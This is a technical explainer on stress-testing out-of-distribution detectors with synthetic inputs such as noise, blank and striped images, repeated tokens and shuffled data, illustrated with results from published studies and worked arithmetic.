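When noise images get similar top probabilities, FPR95 tends to be close to 0% or 100%. If every noise image gets the same top probability and 84% of ID images get a higher one, the AUROC is 0.84. The FPR95 threshold accepts the 95% of ID images with the highest top probabilities, so it also accepts all the noise, and FPR95 is 100%. If 96% of ID images ranked above the noise instead, the AUROC would be 0.96 and FPR95 would be 0%.

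Results from Liang and colleagues nearly fit this pattern. The table gives the AUROC and FPR95 of maximum softmax probability on two kinds of network. CIFAR-100 is a set of small photographs like CIFAR-10, but with 100 classes. The OOD photographs are crops from TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

| Network and ID data | Uniform noise | Clipped Gaussian noise | OOD photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
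| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.965, 23.5% | 0.975, 12.3% | 0.953, 34.7% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.992, 1.6% | 0.995, 0.3% | 0.929, 38.9% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.832, 88.3% | 0.818, 95.4% | 0.830, 67.8% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.841, 98.2% | 0.843, 99.2% | 0.820, 66.6% |

FPR95 ranges from 0.3% to 99.2% on noise, but only from about 35% to 68% on photographs. In the last row, Gaussian noise has a slightly better AUROC than the photographs, yet the detector accepts nearly all of the noise and only two thirds of the photographs. Noise scores bunched on one side of the threshold would explain this. That explanation fits the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 less well, since its noise scores must be spread widely enough to fall on both sides.

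A sample of 10,000 images gives FPR95 a sampling error of at most half a percentage point, but only for one noise recipe on one trained network. Retraining the network may move all the noise images across the threshold. In *The Effect of Optimization Methods on the Robustness of Out-of-Distribution Detection Approaches*, Abdelzad, Czarnecki and Salay (2020) trained the same small network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, with seven different optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights during training. The seven classifiers had similar accuracies, from 95.6% to 97.1%, but the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance on uniform noise varied widely among them. Mahalanobis distance did much better than maximum softmax probability with one optimiser and worse with another. Testing five retrained networks on 100 noise images each would be more informative than testing one network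 on 10,000.

Bunching also makes it suspiciously easy to tune a detector on noise. ODIN, a detector by Liang and colleagues, divides the logits by a constant before the softmax and shifts each input slightly to raise its top probability. They tuned both settings separately for each OOD set, using 1,000 held-out images from it. ODIN then wrongly accepted at most 1% of the noise, even on the CIFAR-100 networks where the plain softmax had accepted nearly all of it. But if noise images are nearly interchangeable for the detector, tuning on 1,000 of them is almost the same as tuning on the test set.

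### Detecting noise without learning anything

The absolute difference between neighbouring pixels in the same colour channel, averaged over the image, can separate noise from photographs. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the expected average for uniform noise is 1/3. Two random points cut the interval into three pieces, which by symmetry have the same average length, and the difference between the points is the length of the middle piece. The average is about 0.47 for clipped Gaussian noise and 0.5 for rescaled Rademacher noise.

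Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, because most of them belong to the same surface. As an illustration, take a photograph whose values have a standard deviation of 0.25 and whose neighbouring pixels have a correlation of 0.95. If the differences are roughly Gaussian, they average

$$0.25\times\sqrt{2(1-0.95)}\times\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.06,$$

about a fifth of the figure for uniform noise. The noise figure also barely varies. Over all horizontal and vertical neighbours in a 32-by-32 colour image, its standard deviation is about 0.004. A detector that flagged every image above 0.25 would catch essentially all three kinds of noise and accept most photographs. It would also accept photographs of any unfamiliar object, since it measures only roughness. Tack and colleagues' pixel-smoothness score, which exposed the faulty resizing in two OOD sets, squares the differences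 and would separate noise even more widely.

A learned detector may catch noise in a similar way. The detector in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output* (Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) uses one of a classifier's early layers, in which each channel applies one small filter across the image. It averages the strength of each filter's response over all positions, then scores the resulting list of numbers with a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the ID data. Early filters typically respond to edges and local contrast, so their average responses resemble the neighbouring-pixel figure but contain more detail.

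The early-layer detector detected all the noise on every network in the study. The next table gives FPR95 for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on clipped Gaussian noise, generated as in the ODIN paper. Mahalanobis distance here uses the logits instead of the features.

| Detector | Uniform noise | Clipped Gaussian noise | TinyImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 47.7% | 68.5% | 63.4% |
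| ODIN | 59.4% | 89.3% | 44.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.04% | 0.0% | 79.7% |
| Early-layer detector | 0.0% | 0.0% | 13.7% |

Mahalanobis distance is almost perfect on noise but the worst of the four detectors on photographs, where it misses four fifths of the unfamiliar images. ODIN is the worst on noise but second best on photographs, so choosing between the two by their noise results would mean picking the worse one for photographs. ODIN's noise result also suggests that results may not transfer between networks, since the ODIN paper reports at most 1% for the same noise recipe and ID data.

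The early-layer detector does well on both, though its result on photographs may be somewhat inflated because the study used TinyImageNet to choose which layer to monitor. On another set of scene photographs, iSUN, the detector accepted 20.6%.

Mahalanobis distance does not always detect noise. In the same study, it accepted 26.7% of the Gaussian noise and 30.7% of the uniform noise on a small network trained on handwritten digits, while maximum softmax probability accepted 1.7% and 3.8%.

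### Why a classifier can be confident about noise

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large family of networks, including ReLU networks, almost always becomes highly confident far from the data. The units in a ReLU network output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise.

1. Fix which units are on and which are off. Each remaining operation is then linear apart from added constants, so every logit has the form $f_k(x)=v_k\cdot x+a_k$, where $v_k$ is a list of weights and $a_k$ a constant.
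2. The on-off patterns divide the space of inputs into a finite number of regions with flat boundaries. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* writes each region as an intersection of half-spaces, which makes it convex.
3. Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. The point $\alpha x$ moves outward along a straight line. A straight line cannot leave a convex region and come back, and there are only finitely many regions, so beyond some distance the point stays in one region for good.
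4. From then on, each logit is $\alpha(v_k\cdot x)+a_k$. If one class has the largest slope $v_k\cdot x$, its lead over every other class grows in proportion to $\alpha$.
5. The softmax turns a growing lead into a probability that approaches 1.

Suppose there are ten classes and the leading logit exceeds each of the other nine by $2\alpha$. The top probability is then 0.45 at $\alpha=1$, 0.98 at $\alpha=3$ and 0.9996 at $\alpha=5$, even though the input has only become larger and doesn't look any more like one of the classes.

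The word "almost" is needed because two classes can tie for the largest slope in some directions. If no two classes have identical weights in a region, a randomly chosen direction has zero probability of giving a tie. This condition fails, for example, in a region where every unit in the last hidden layer is off, because all the slopes are then zero and the logits stop changing.

The theorem concerns confidence, and other scores can behave differently along the same line. Energy depends mostly on the value of the largest logit. If the largest logit slope is positive, energy falls without limit and the detector scores the input as increasingly normal. If all the slopes are negative, energy rises and the detector eventually flags the input, although the top probability still approaches 1. The features also grow in proportion to $\alpha$ unless they have stopped changing, so their Mahalanobis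 distance normally increases, which is one reason it can detect inputs that confidence misses.

### How far the theorem applies to images

Pixel values in an image file must stay between 0 and 1, so an image can't move arbitrarily far out in input space. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* points out that this rules out arbitrarily high confidence. Bounded inputs keep the logits bounded, so the top probability can't get arbitrarily close to 1. This limit is not very reassuring, however, because the ceiling for a given network could still be 0.99999.

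Noise images can be scaled almost no further from mid-grey without leaving the valid pixel range. Uniform noise lies at a distance of about 16 from a mid-grey image, clipped Gaussian noise at about 24, and rescaled Rademacher noise at 27.7, the maximum for a 32-by-32 colour image. A uniform noise image nearly always contains a value within 0.001 of an end of the range, so increasing its contrast by even 0.2% would push a value outside. The theorem describes what happens at some sufficiently large distance but doesn't establish whether 16 or 27.7 is large enough, so it doesn't predict whether a particular classifier will be confident about noise.

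In experiments, this depends on the classifier. In the early-layer study, maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.081 on uniform noise with a VGG-type network trained on CIFAR-100. In about 92% of pairs, the network was more confident about the noise than about a real test image. With the Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 in the ODIN paper, the AUROC on the same kind of noise was 0.992. Networks that the theorem does not cover can also be overconfident. The digit classifier that gave Gaussian noise 91% confidence used GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, so the theorem does not strictly apply to it.

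The theorem applies more directly to inputs without a natural upper limit, such as account balances or sensor readings in physical units. If someone enters a reading in millimetres into a network trained on metres, the value is 1,000 times too large. A tester can multiply real inputs by 2, 10 and 1,000 and check whether the top probability rises.

For images, Hein and colleagues propose a remedy during training. The simpler version, as the survey describes it, trains the network to give low confidence on examples from outside the ID data, but it needs many samples to cover the space. The stronger version searches near each sample for the point where the network is most confident and lowers the confidence there. This makes sense because noise concentrates, so thousands of random noise images are nearly the same to the network, while a deliberate search can find inputs that random drawing would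 practically never produce. Hein and colleagues report that the stronger version greatly reduced confidence far from the training data without harming the classifier's accuracy.

### What a noise test can establish

A noise test is most useful when the detector fails it. If a confidence-based detector accepts 99% of the noise, the classifier is probably grossly overconfident. The test takes little effort and needs no OOD images. Noise can also be harder to detect than photographs. With a CIFAR-100 classifier, Hendrycks and Gimpel found an AUROC of 0.88 for Gaussian noise and 0.91 for photographs of scenes. The classifier's average top probability was 77% on the noise and 56% on the scenes.

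Noise also simulates some hardware failures, such as a broken sensor that transmits static or a corrupted file that decodes into random values. The match is rough because real faults often leave bands, repeated rows or a faint image, so their pixels are not independent. An engineer who knows how a particular camera fails would do better to test on recordings of those failures.

As with black frames, passing is only weak evidence that a detector works well. Recent detectors leave little room for improvement on noise, although Bitterwolf and colleagues found failures on Rademacher noise among ImageNet detectors. Miao and colleagues tested four methods that train on additional outlier images, using a version of CIFAR-10 with unequal class sizes as ID data. The methods wrongly accepted between 0.01% and 2.3% of Gaussian and Rademacher noise. They also report results on CIFAR-100 photographs for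 three of the methods. The energy-based method accepted 2.0% of the Gaussian noise but 61.7% of the photographs, and the best of the three accepted 0.08% of the noise but 45.5% of the photographs.

Noise differs from a photograph in colour values, contrast and smoothness, and it contains no objects, so a tester can't tell which of these differences a detector responded to. Shuffling a photograph's pixels or smoothing the noise can separate some of these differences. Testing on noise also doesn't show whether a detector would flag an unfamiliar animal photographed with the usual camera, because there the pixel statistics are ordinary and only the object is new.

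## Blank, striped and other simple synthetic inputs

A blank image is the opposite extreme from noise, because all its pixels are the same colour. The roughness detector that catches noise by comparing neighbouring pixels would give a blank image a roughness of zero and accept it. A tester who used only noise would miss this failure.

Bitterwolf and colleagues assembled 17 kinds of simple synthetic images to test ImageNet detectors and called them OOD unit tests. They credit several of the recipes to earlier papers. Their main addition is a rule for interpreting the results.

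### How to build them

Five of the 17 tests use noise or shuffled photographs. The table describes the other twelve, with colour values from 0 to 1.

| Input | Recipe | Closest real fault |
|---|---|---|
| Black | every value 0 | covered lens, dead sensor |
| White | every value 1 | extreme overexposure |
| Grey | one random value for all channels and pixels | lens blocked by something featureless |
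| Single colour | one random colour for the whole image | coloured object against the lens, "no signal" screen |
| Three stripes | three equal bands, horizontal or vertical, each a random colour | test pattern in place of the picture |
| Three primary stripes | the same, but with every channel at 0 or 1 | test pattern in place of the picture |
| Horizontal stripes | 4, 5, 7, 10, 15 or 20 equal bands, each a random colour | faulty readout of sensor rows |
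| Vertical stripes | the same, turned on its side | faulty readout of sensor columns |
| Smooth noise | heavily blurred uniform noise, stretched to the full range | badly defocused lens |
| Smooth noise, by channel | the same, but with each colour channel stretched separately | badly defocused lens |
| Smooth colour | blurred noise that varies gently around one random colour | defocused view of a plain surface |
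| Blobs | blurred random 0s and 1s, with everything below 0.75 then set to 0 | none obvious, perhaps drops on the lens |

Bitterwolf and colleagues link only the black, white and grey images to real faults, namely camera malfunction and occlusion. The other entries in the last column are rough matches. A camera with a readout fault, for example, is unlikely to produce twenty equal bands in unrelated colours.

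The stretching step matters for smooth noise. A Gaussian blur of width $\sigma$ pixels divides the standard deviation of independent noise by about $2\sigma\sqrt{\pi}$. The recipe picks $\sigma$ from six values between 10 and 85. The standard deviation of uniform noise falls from 0.289 to about 0.008 at $\sigma = 10$ and about 0.001 at $\sigma = 85$. An ordinary image file stores brightness in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004, so without stretching, the widest blurs would be saved as almost uniform grey images.

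The same formula describes the blobs. Their random values are 1 with probability 0.7, so the blurred image has a mean of 0.7, just under the cutoff of 0.75. About 28% of the values stay above the cutoff with the narrowest blur in the recipe, 1.5 pixels, and about 6% with the widest, 4 pixels. The result is a dark image with soft, brightly coloured spots.

The twelve sets also differ in how varied their images are. Each has 400 images, with the same sizes and file formats as random ImageNet images. The 400 black images are therefore the same picture in different sizes, and a detector will usually accept all or none of them. It takes one number to specify the shade of a grey image, three to specify a single colour, and 60 to specify the colours of 20 stripes.

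### Counting failures

A detector fails a unit test when it accepts more than 10% of the set at the FPR95 threshold. Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest 10% as a default and let the user choose another limit. They report the number of failed tests instead of averaging the error rates. A strong detector should fail none.

A detector can have a low average error rate and still fail one test completely. When used with one vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches, the ViM detector wrongly accepts every white image and 46% of the grey ones. It does well on the other 15 tests, so its average error rate over all 17 is about 9%, which would pass a 10% limit.

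A detector that gives random scores fails this kind of test, although it passes a null test on clean data. Its threshold for accepting 95% of ID images would also accept about 95% of every synthetic set, so it would fail all 17 tests.

The rule is sensitive to sampling error. With 400 images and a true error rate of 10%, the measured rate has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, so results of 9% and 11% are practically indistinguishable. This matters little for black images, where the result is normally 0% or 100%, but it can change the outcome of a stripe test.

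The number of failed tests also depends on how the list divides up possible inputs. On a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with about 21,800 classes, Mahalanobis distance fails the black, white, grey and Rademacher noise tests. Black and white are the ends of the grey range, so three of the four failures probably have one cause. A list with ten shades of grey would make the same detector look much worse.

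### Which detectors accept a black image

The next table gives the percentage of each synthetic set that each of four detectors accepts. The cosine detector scores an image by the smallest angle between its feature vector and any class mean.

| Network and detector | Black | White | Grey | Single colour | Horizontal stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet-1K only: softmax | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
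| ConvNeXt, ImageNet-1K only: cosine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27.5 |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet-1K only: Mahalanobis | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87.5 |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet-1K only: ViM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.0 |
| ConvNeXt, pretrained: softmax | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13.5 |
| ConvNeXt, pretrained: cosine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt, pretrained: Mahalanobis | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2.8 | 0 |
| ConvNeXt, pretrained: ViM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 0 |
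| Vision transformer, pretrained: Mahalanobis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformer, pretrained: ViM | 0 | 100 | 46.0 | 0.5 | 0 |

On the ConvNeXt trained only on ImageNet-1K, Mahalanobis distance and ViM accept every black image, while the softmax and cosine detectors accept none. The cosine detector uses the same features as Mahalanobis distance, so Mahalanobis distance fails even though those features contain enough information to reject a black image.

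Mahalanobis distance, relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM each fail several tests on at least 21 of the 26 models, while the cosine detector does so on seven.

Pretraining generally reduces failures, but Bitterwolf and colleagues trust the three feature-based detectors on the unit tests only with a few pretrained networks. One of these is BiT, a large convolutional network on which the ranking reverses. Mahalanobis distance and ViM pass all 17 tests, while maximum softmax probability fails 11. The results depend on both the detector and the network, so a tester has to repeat the tests after changing either.

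A detector that passes the blank tests can still accept stripes. On the ConvNeXt without pretraining, the softmax detector rejects every blank image but accepts 60.5% of the horizontal stripes. On the pretrained ConvNeXt, it accepts 13.5% of horizontal stripes but only 0.2% of vertical ones, although the recipes differ only in orientation. One possible reason is that landscapes often consist of horizontal layers, such as sky, sea and sand, and ImageNet includes a seashore class.

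*ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) extended the list to 25 synthetic types, with 500 images of each. Its ID images show nuts, grains and other foods falling past the camera of an industrial sorting machine. The synthetic images are meant to expose weaknesses to camera failures, corrupted data and transmission errors. One type swaps an image's colour channels, so that red might become blue, but keeps every shape. In a plot of one network's features, these images lie closer to the ID data than most other synthetic images do.

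On this dataset, ViM accepts 14.1% of the synthetic images on average and Mahalanobis distance accepts 23.7%, compared with 53.8% for energy and 62.4% for maximum softmax probability. The Gram-matrix detector accepts only 0.4%. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that feature-based detectors benefit from the uniform photography, which gives the network a more orderly feature space than varied internet photographs would.

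The main comparison averages over all 25 input types, four classification tasks and two network designs. ViM's 14.1% could therefore mean that it accepts about one image in seven of every type, or that it accepts everything from three or four types and almost nothing from the rest. An operator would need to know which, because a detector with the second pattern might never flag a disconnected camera.

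Krumpl and colleagues also report results with a threshold that accepts 99% of ID images, because rejecting 5% of good produce is usually unacceptable in food sorting. At that threshold, ViM accepts 23.9% of the synthetic images and the Gram-matrix detector accepts 2.4%.

### Why black can fail where single colours pass

The pretrained ConvNeXt is the clearest case. With Mahalanobis distance or ViM, it accepts every black, white and grey image but almost no random single colours. The single-colour set is unlikely to cover black, because random sampling almost never produces it. The chance that all three channels fall below 0.1 is $0.1^3$, or one in a thousand, so a set of 400 random colours contains 0.4 such images on average.

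Random colours are rarely grey either. The probability that three independent values all lie within a distance $r$ of one another is

$$3r^2-2r^3,$$

which is 0.028 for $r=0.1$. A detector that accepted every nearly colourless image and rejected all others would therefore accept only about 3% of the single-colour set and pass. The actual rates of 2.8% and 0.5% fit a narrow zone of acceptance around grey.

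Sampling explains why the single-colour test misses the problem, but not why the detectors accept colourless images. They may do so partly because many training photographs show products on white backgrounds and some are black and white. The Mahalanobis formula is another possible explanation.

Suppose a network has 1,000 independent features. A typical ID photograph differs a little from its class mean in each feature, and each difference adds about 1 to the squared distance. The total is around 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45, so a threshold that accepts 95% of photographs lies near 1,074. A blank image that is five standard deviations from the mean in ten features and exactly at the mean in the other 990 has a squared distance of only $10\times 25=250$. The detector therefore rates it as more normal than any photograph, even though ten of its features have values that no photograph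 would produce.

ViM has a related gap. Its residual does not measure differences within the principal subspace, so it stays small if a black image moves the features mainly inside that subspace. The cosine detector does not rescale or discard directions, so it may still detect the change. An engineer could test this explanation by breaking down a black image's Mahalanobis distance by direction and comparing it with the distance for ordinary photographs.

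### Density models prefer simple images

A detector based on a density model can make a similar mistake, because many such models give simple images higher likelihood than their training images. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) credits early evidence of this likelihood paradox to Nalisnick and colleagues. Several groups have repeated experiments in which models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs gave higher likelihood to handwritten digits and to SVHN, a set of house numbers cropped from street photographs, than to CIFAR-10 images.

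The effect persists in newer models. Bomatter and colleagues trained a continuous normalising flow, a model that gradually turns random noise into an image. The process is reversible, so the model can calculate the likelihood of any image. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and SVHN as OOD data, the negative log-likelihood had an AUROC of 0.105. This means that when an SVHN house number was paired with a CIFAR-10 test photograph, the house number had the higher likelihood about nine times out of ten.

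A toy model shows how this can happen without any error in the model. Suppose each colour value differs from its neighbour by a random Gaussian step with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $d_i$ is the $i$-th difference, the log-likelihood is

$$\log p(x)=\text{constant}-\sum_i\frac{d_i^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

A typical image has an average $d_i^2$ of $\sigma^2$, so each difference lowers the log-likelihood by 1/2 on average, and roughly 3,072 differences lower it by about 1,536. In a blank image every difference is zero, so it has the highest likelihood of any image, although the model would practically never generate one. If the toy model treats all starting colours alike, all-black, all-white and all-pink images share this highest likelihood.

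The toy model also predicts that blurring a photograph or lowering its contrast will raise its likelihood, since both make neighbouring pixels more alike, and that adding noise will lower it. Bomatter and colleagues found this pattern with altered CIFAR-10 images. When they used negative log-likelihood to distinguish altered images from originals, the AUROC was 0.20 for Gaussian blur, 0.19 for altered contrast and 1.00 for Gaussian noise. A likelihood detector would therefore easily flag images from a noisy sensor but rate many blurred images as more normal than sharp ones.

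### The complexity correction

Serrà and colleagues, whose work Bomatter and colleagues summarise, noticed that likelihood is closely related to how well an image compresses. They proposed a correction for it:

$$S(x)=-L(x)-c(x).$$

Here $L(x)$ is the log-likelihood and $c(x)$ is the size of the compressed image, for example as a PNG file. Both are in bits per colour value.

The following numbers are invented to show the arithmetic:

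| Image | $-L$ | $c$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID photograph | 3.5 | 5.5 | −2.0 |
| House number | 2.5 | 3.5 | −1.0 |
| Black image | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Without the correction, the photograph looks most anomalous and the black image least. The correction reverses this order because it adjusts for how many bits each image needs when compressed. The photograph needs many bits, which offsets its low likelihood, while the black image needs almost none and so gets little adjustment.

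The correction amounts to a likelihood ratio. A compressor that stores an image in $c$ bits behaves like a probability model that gives the image a probability of $2^{-c}$. The score therefore compares the trained model with a general-purpose one, PNG, and is high when the trained model gives the image a lower probability than PNG does.

The correction is less reliable than the example suggests. The table gives AUROCs from Bomatter and colleagues, who developed the method in the last column. CelebA contains celebrity faces, here reduced to 32 by 32 pixels.

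| Trained on → tested against | Likelihood | Complexity correction | Typicality | Signal in the Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.105 | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | 0.496 | 0.615 | 0.421 | 0.671 |
| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.729 | 0.954 | 0.986 |
| SVHN → CelebA | 0.999 | 0.884 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| CelebA → CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.224 | 0.688 | 0.910 |
| CelebA → SVHN | 0.179 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.986 |

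The correction helps greatly in the well-known case where the model trains on CIFAR-10 and the OOD images are house numbers. It hurts when the model trains on house numbers, because the OOD photographs already have low likelihood and the correction raises their scores for being more complex. With faces as ID data, it does far worse than chance. The formula uses one extra bit of file size to offset exactly one bit of lost likelihood, but this ratio isn't guaranteed to be right for a particular model and dataset. It also needs a suitable compressor, which may not exist for unusual kinds of data.

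### Competing explanations

Nalisnick and colleagues later argued that likelihood measures the wrong thing, because a model may almost never generate the images to which it gives the highest density. They proposed a typicality test, which asks whether an image's likelihood is close to the average for ID data:

$$S(x)=\bigl|-L(x)-H\bigr|,$$

where $H$ is the average negative log-likelihood of the training images. A black image would then fail for being too likely. The same idea would repair the Mahalanobis example, since a squared distance of 250 is also far from the usual 1,000.

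The typicality test has trouble with varied ID data. CIFAR-10 contains some very simple photographs with plain backgrounds, and Bomatter and colleagues found that the test rated these as the most anomalous images, above every house-number image. The test also fails when the OOD images have ordinary likelihoods. Its AUROC was 0.421, slightly worse than guessing, when faces were the OOD data for the CIFAR-10 model.

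Lily Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath rejected the typicality explanation and blamed errors in the models' density estimates. The toy model shows that a blank image can have the highest density without any such error. Estimation error could matter more for images of house numbers, because they are varied and a perfect model of CIFAR-10 might well give them very low density.

Kamkari and colleagues studied local dimension, the number of independent ways an image can vary according to the model. A set of images with very few dimensions can contain a negligible amount of probability even if its density is very high. The set of all single-colour images is an extreme example, with only three dimensions, one for each colour channel, in a space of 3,072. Kamkari and colleagues' method combines likelihood with an estimate of local dimension, but Bomatter and colleagues consider the calculation too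 demanding for modern flow models.

Other researchers suggest that the likelihood a model learns to assign to an image may depend mostly on local details, such as the similarity of neighbouring pixels, which vary little from one photograph collection to another. The objects in the image would then contribute too little to affect the ranking. This explanation is compatible with the typicality one, and the toy model combines the two, since it captures only relationships between neighbouring pixels and gives its highest density to an image it would almost never produce.

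Bomatter and colleagues run the flow backwards, from image to noise, and score the result without using likelihood. For an ID image, the 3,072 noise values should look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian. One statistic checks the shape of their distribution, and another checks for repeating patterns among them. The score uses whichever statistic is more unusual compared with its values on held-out ID images.

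The method has the best AUROC in five of the six comparisons, but the network does not convert large patches of constant colour into proper Gaussian noise, even in ID photographs. As a result, the distribution check would probably catch a blank frame, but it also flags some CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds. Tests of such a detector on blank images should therefore include ID photographs with large plain areas, to see whether it can tell the two apart.

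### Repeated tokens

The closest counterpart in text is a single token, meaning a word or part of a word, repeated many times. A language model predicts each token from those before it, and a simple detector can use the average surprise over the $T$ tokens as its score:

$$S(x)=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

After a long run of the same token, a model will often predict that token again with high probability, even if the text is meaningless.

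Suppose that in a sequence of one repeated token, the first token has a surprise of 10, the next five average 4 each, and every later one has a surprise of about 0.05 (a probability of 0.95). The average surprise is then 3.0 over ten repetitions but only 0.2 over 200. If ordinary prose averages 3, a detector that flags high surprise would rate the short sequence as typical and the long one as far more normal than prose. A sequence of random tokens, the textual equivalent of noise, would normally get a high score.

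Because the result depends on length, the tester should try several lengths and report them along with the repeated token. Different tokens are also worth trying, since a model may predict that a row of dashes will continue but not a row of surnames. Repeated phrases are harder to catch for a filter that checks only for identical neighbouring tokens. Such inputs can come from a stuck key, a faulty script or another language model caught in a loop.

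The remedies for images can also be applied to text, with similar drawbacks. A detector can flag unusually low surprise as well as high, or compare the surprise with the compressed size of the text. Either check could also flag legitimate repetitive text, such as song lyrics, tables and legal boilerplate, so the ID test data should include some.

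## Shuffled data

A shuffled input contains the parts of a real input in a different order. What it tests depends on which relationships between those parts the shuffle destroys.

### What each shuffle keeps

| Shuffle | What it keeps exactly | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels within an image | every pixel's colour, and so the average brightness and contrast | shapes, edges and textures |
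| Patches within an image (a jigsaw) | everything inside each patch | the layout, and continuity across patch borders |
| Words within a sentence | the words, their counts and the length | word order and grammar |
| Timesteps within a series | the set of readings at each timestep | trends, rhythms and the similarity of successive readings |
| One column of a table, across rows | the values in that column, and every other column | that column's relationship with the others |
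| Nucleotides, with pair counts kept | the number of each letter and of each adjacent pair | longer patterns |

Small changes to a shuffling method can change which properties of the data it preserves. Bitterwolf and colleagues shuffle a photograph's pixels by moving each pixel's red, green and blue values together. Shuffling the three channels separately would keep the values in each channel but create colours that the photograph never had. In a time series, shuffling only one sensor's readings also destroys their relationship with the other sensors' readings, as in the correlation break on the moon lander. Phase randomisation, by contrast, preserves the similarity of successive readings.

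A shuffle can also leave its input unchanged. Four patches have 24 possible arrangements, including the original, so a random 2×2 jigsaw leaves about 4% of images unchanged. A shuffled three-word sentence comes back unchanged one time in six. If the tester labels these inputs OOD, they contaminate the test set. The tester can avoid this by using only derangements, the arrangements in which no part stays in place, of which four patches have nine. Even a derangement leaves a blank image unchanged and barely changes a photograph that is mostly clear sky.

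### A fresh permutation or a fixed one

The tester can draw a new random order for every input or draw one order and apply it to all of them.

Applying the same permutation to every image only relabels the pixel positions. If pixels 5 and 6 usually have similar colours and the permutation sends them to positions 700 and 12, those two positions will usually have similar colours in the shuffled set. The distance between any two images also stays the same. A fully connected network has no built-in information about which pixels are adjacent, so it could learn from the shuffled images just as well as from the originals. Rearranging its first-layer weights to match the permutation would give exactly the same outputs. This would not work for a convolutional network, because its filters cover only adjacent pixels.

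When each image is shuffled with a fresh permutation, all positions are statistically alike. The average of many shuffled images is close to a single flat colour, and two positions are related only through the overall colours of their image.

Swapped sensor cables, or a table loaded with its columns in the wrong order, permute every input in the same way, while data packets that arrive out of order permute each input differently.

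A fixed permutation also makes the effective sample smaller than the number of rows, since ten thousand rows with the same two columns swapped test only one swap. A detector might miss a swap of two blood pressure readings, whereas swapping age and income would produce absurd rows. The tester should therefore repeat the test with several fixed permutations and report the spread of the results.

### How much a jigsaw breaks

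A 32-by-32 image has 31 pairs of horizontally adjacent pixels in each row, or 992 in total. Cutting it into 16 patches of 8 by 8 pixels takes three vertical cuts, and each cut separates one pair per row. A jigsaw shuffle of the patches can therefore break at most $3\times 32=96$ pairs, or 9.7%. On average it breaks about 91, because patches that were neighbours sometimes land side by side again. The same counts apply to vertically adjacent pixels.

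Randomly permuting the pixels of a 32×32 image breaks nearly all of its 992 pairs of horizontal neighbours. A given pair ends up side by side in its original order with probability $992/(1024\times 1023)$, so on average fewer than one pair survives.

Take the illustrative photograph from the discussion of noise, whose colour values have a standard deviation of 0.25 and differ by 0.063 on average between neighbours. If pixels on opposite sides of a seam are unrelated, they differ by about 0.282. The average difference after the jigsaw is

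$$\frac{896\times 0.063+96\times 0.282}{992}\approx 0.084,$$

compared with 0.282 after a pixel permutation. The roughness detector with a threshold of 0.25 would flag the pixel permutation and accept the jigsaw. Many ordinary photographs are rougher than 0.084. The detector would also miss some pixel permutations, because a shuffled photograph keeps its original contrast. If the standard deviation were 0.15, the average difference after shuffling would be only 0.17.

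Tack and colleagues' pixel-smoothness score squares the differences, which gives the seams more weight. The jigsaw breaks less than a tenth of the pairs but nearly triples the average squared difference, from 0.006 to 0.018. The pixel permutation raises it to 0.125.

Counting pairs also understates the effect on a detector that uses larger areas. The table gives the share of pairs and square windows in a 32-by-32 image that cross at least one cut:

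| Patch width | Patches | Neighbour pairs | 3×3 windows | 7×7 windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 4 | 3.2% | 12.9% | 40.8% |
| 8 pixels | 16 | 9.7% | 36.0% | 90.5% |
| 4 pixels | 64 | 22.6% | 71.6% | 100% |
| 2 pixels | 256 | 48.4% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 pixel | 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An early layer with 3-by-3 filters gives the same responses over almost two thirds of the 16-patch jigsaw as on the original image, but in different places. The score of a detector that averages those responses over the whole image should therefore change much less on the jigsaw than on the pixel permutation. Few responses stay the same in a later layer that combines 7-by-7 areas, so a detector that uses that layer may well react to both.

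The result also depends on resolution, so "a 4×4 jigsaw" is an incomplete description without the image size. In a 224-by-224 image, a jigsaw of 16 patches breaks at most 1.3% of the pairs of neighbouring pixels.

Vision transformers add another complication because they also divide the image into patches. With 16-pixel patches and a 224-pixel image, a 2×2 jigsaw cuts along patch boundaries, so it changes the patches' positions but not their contents. A 4×4 jigsaw has 56-pixel pieces, so some of its cuts run through the middle of patches and alter their contents.

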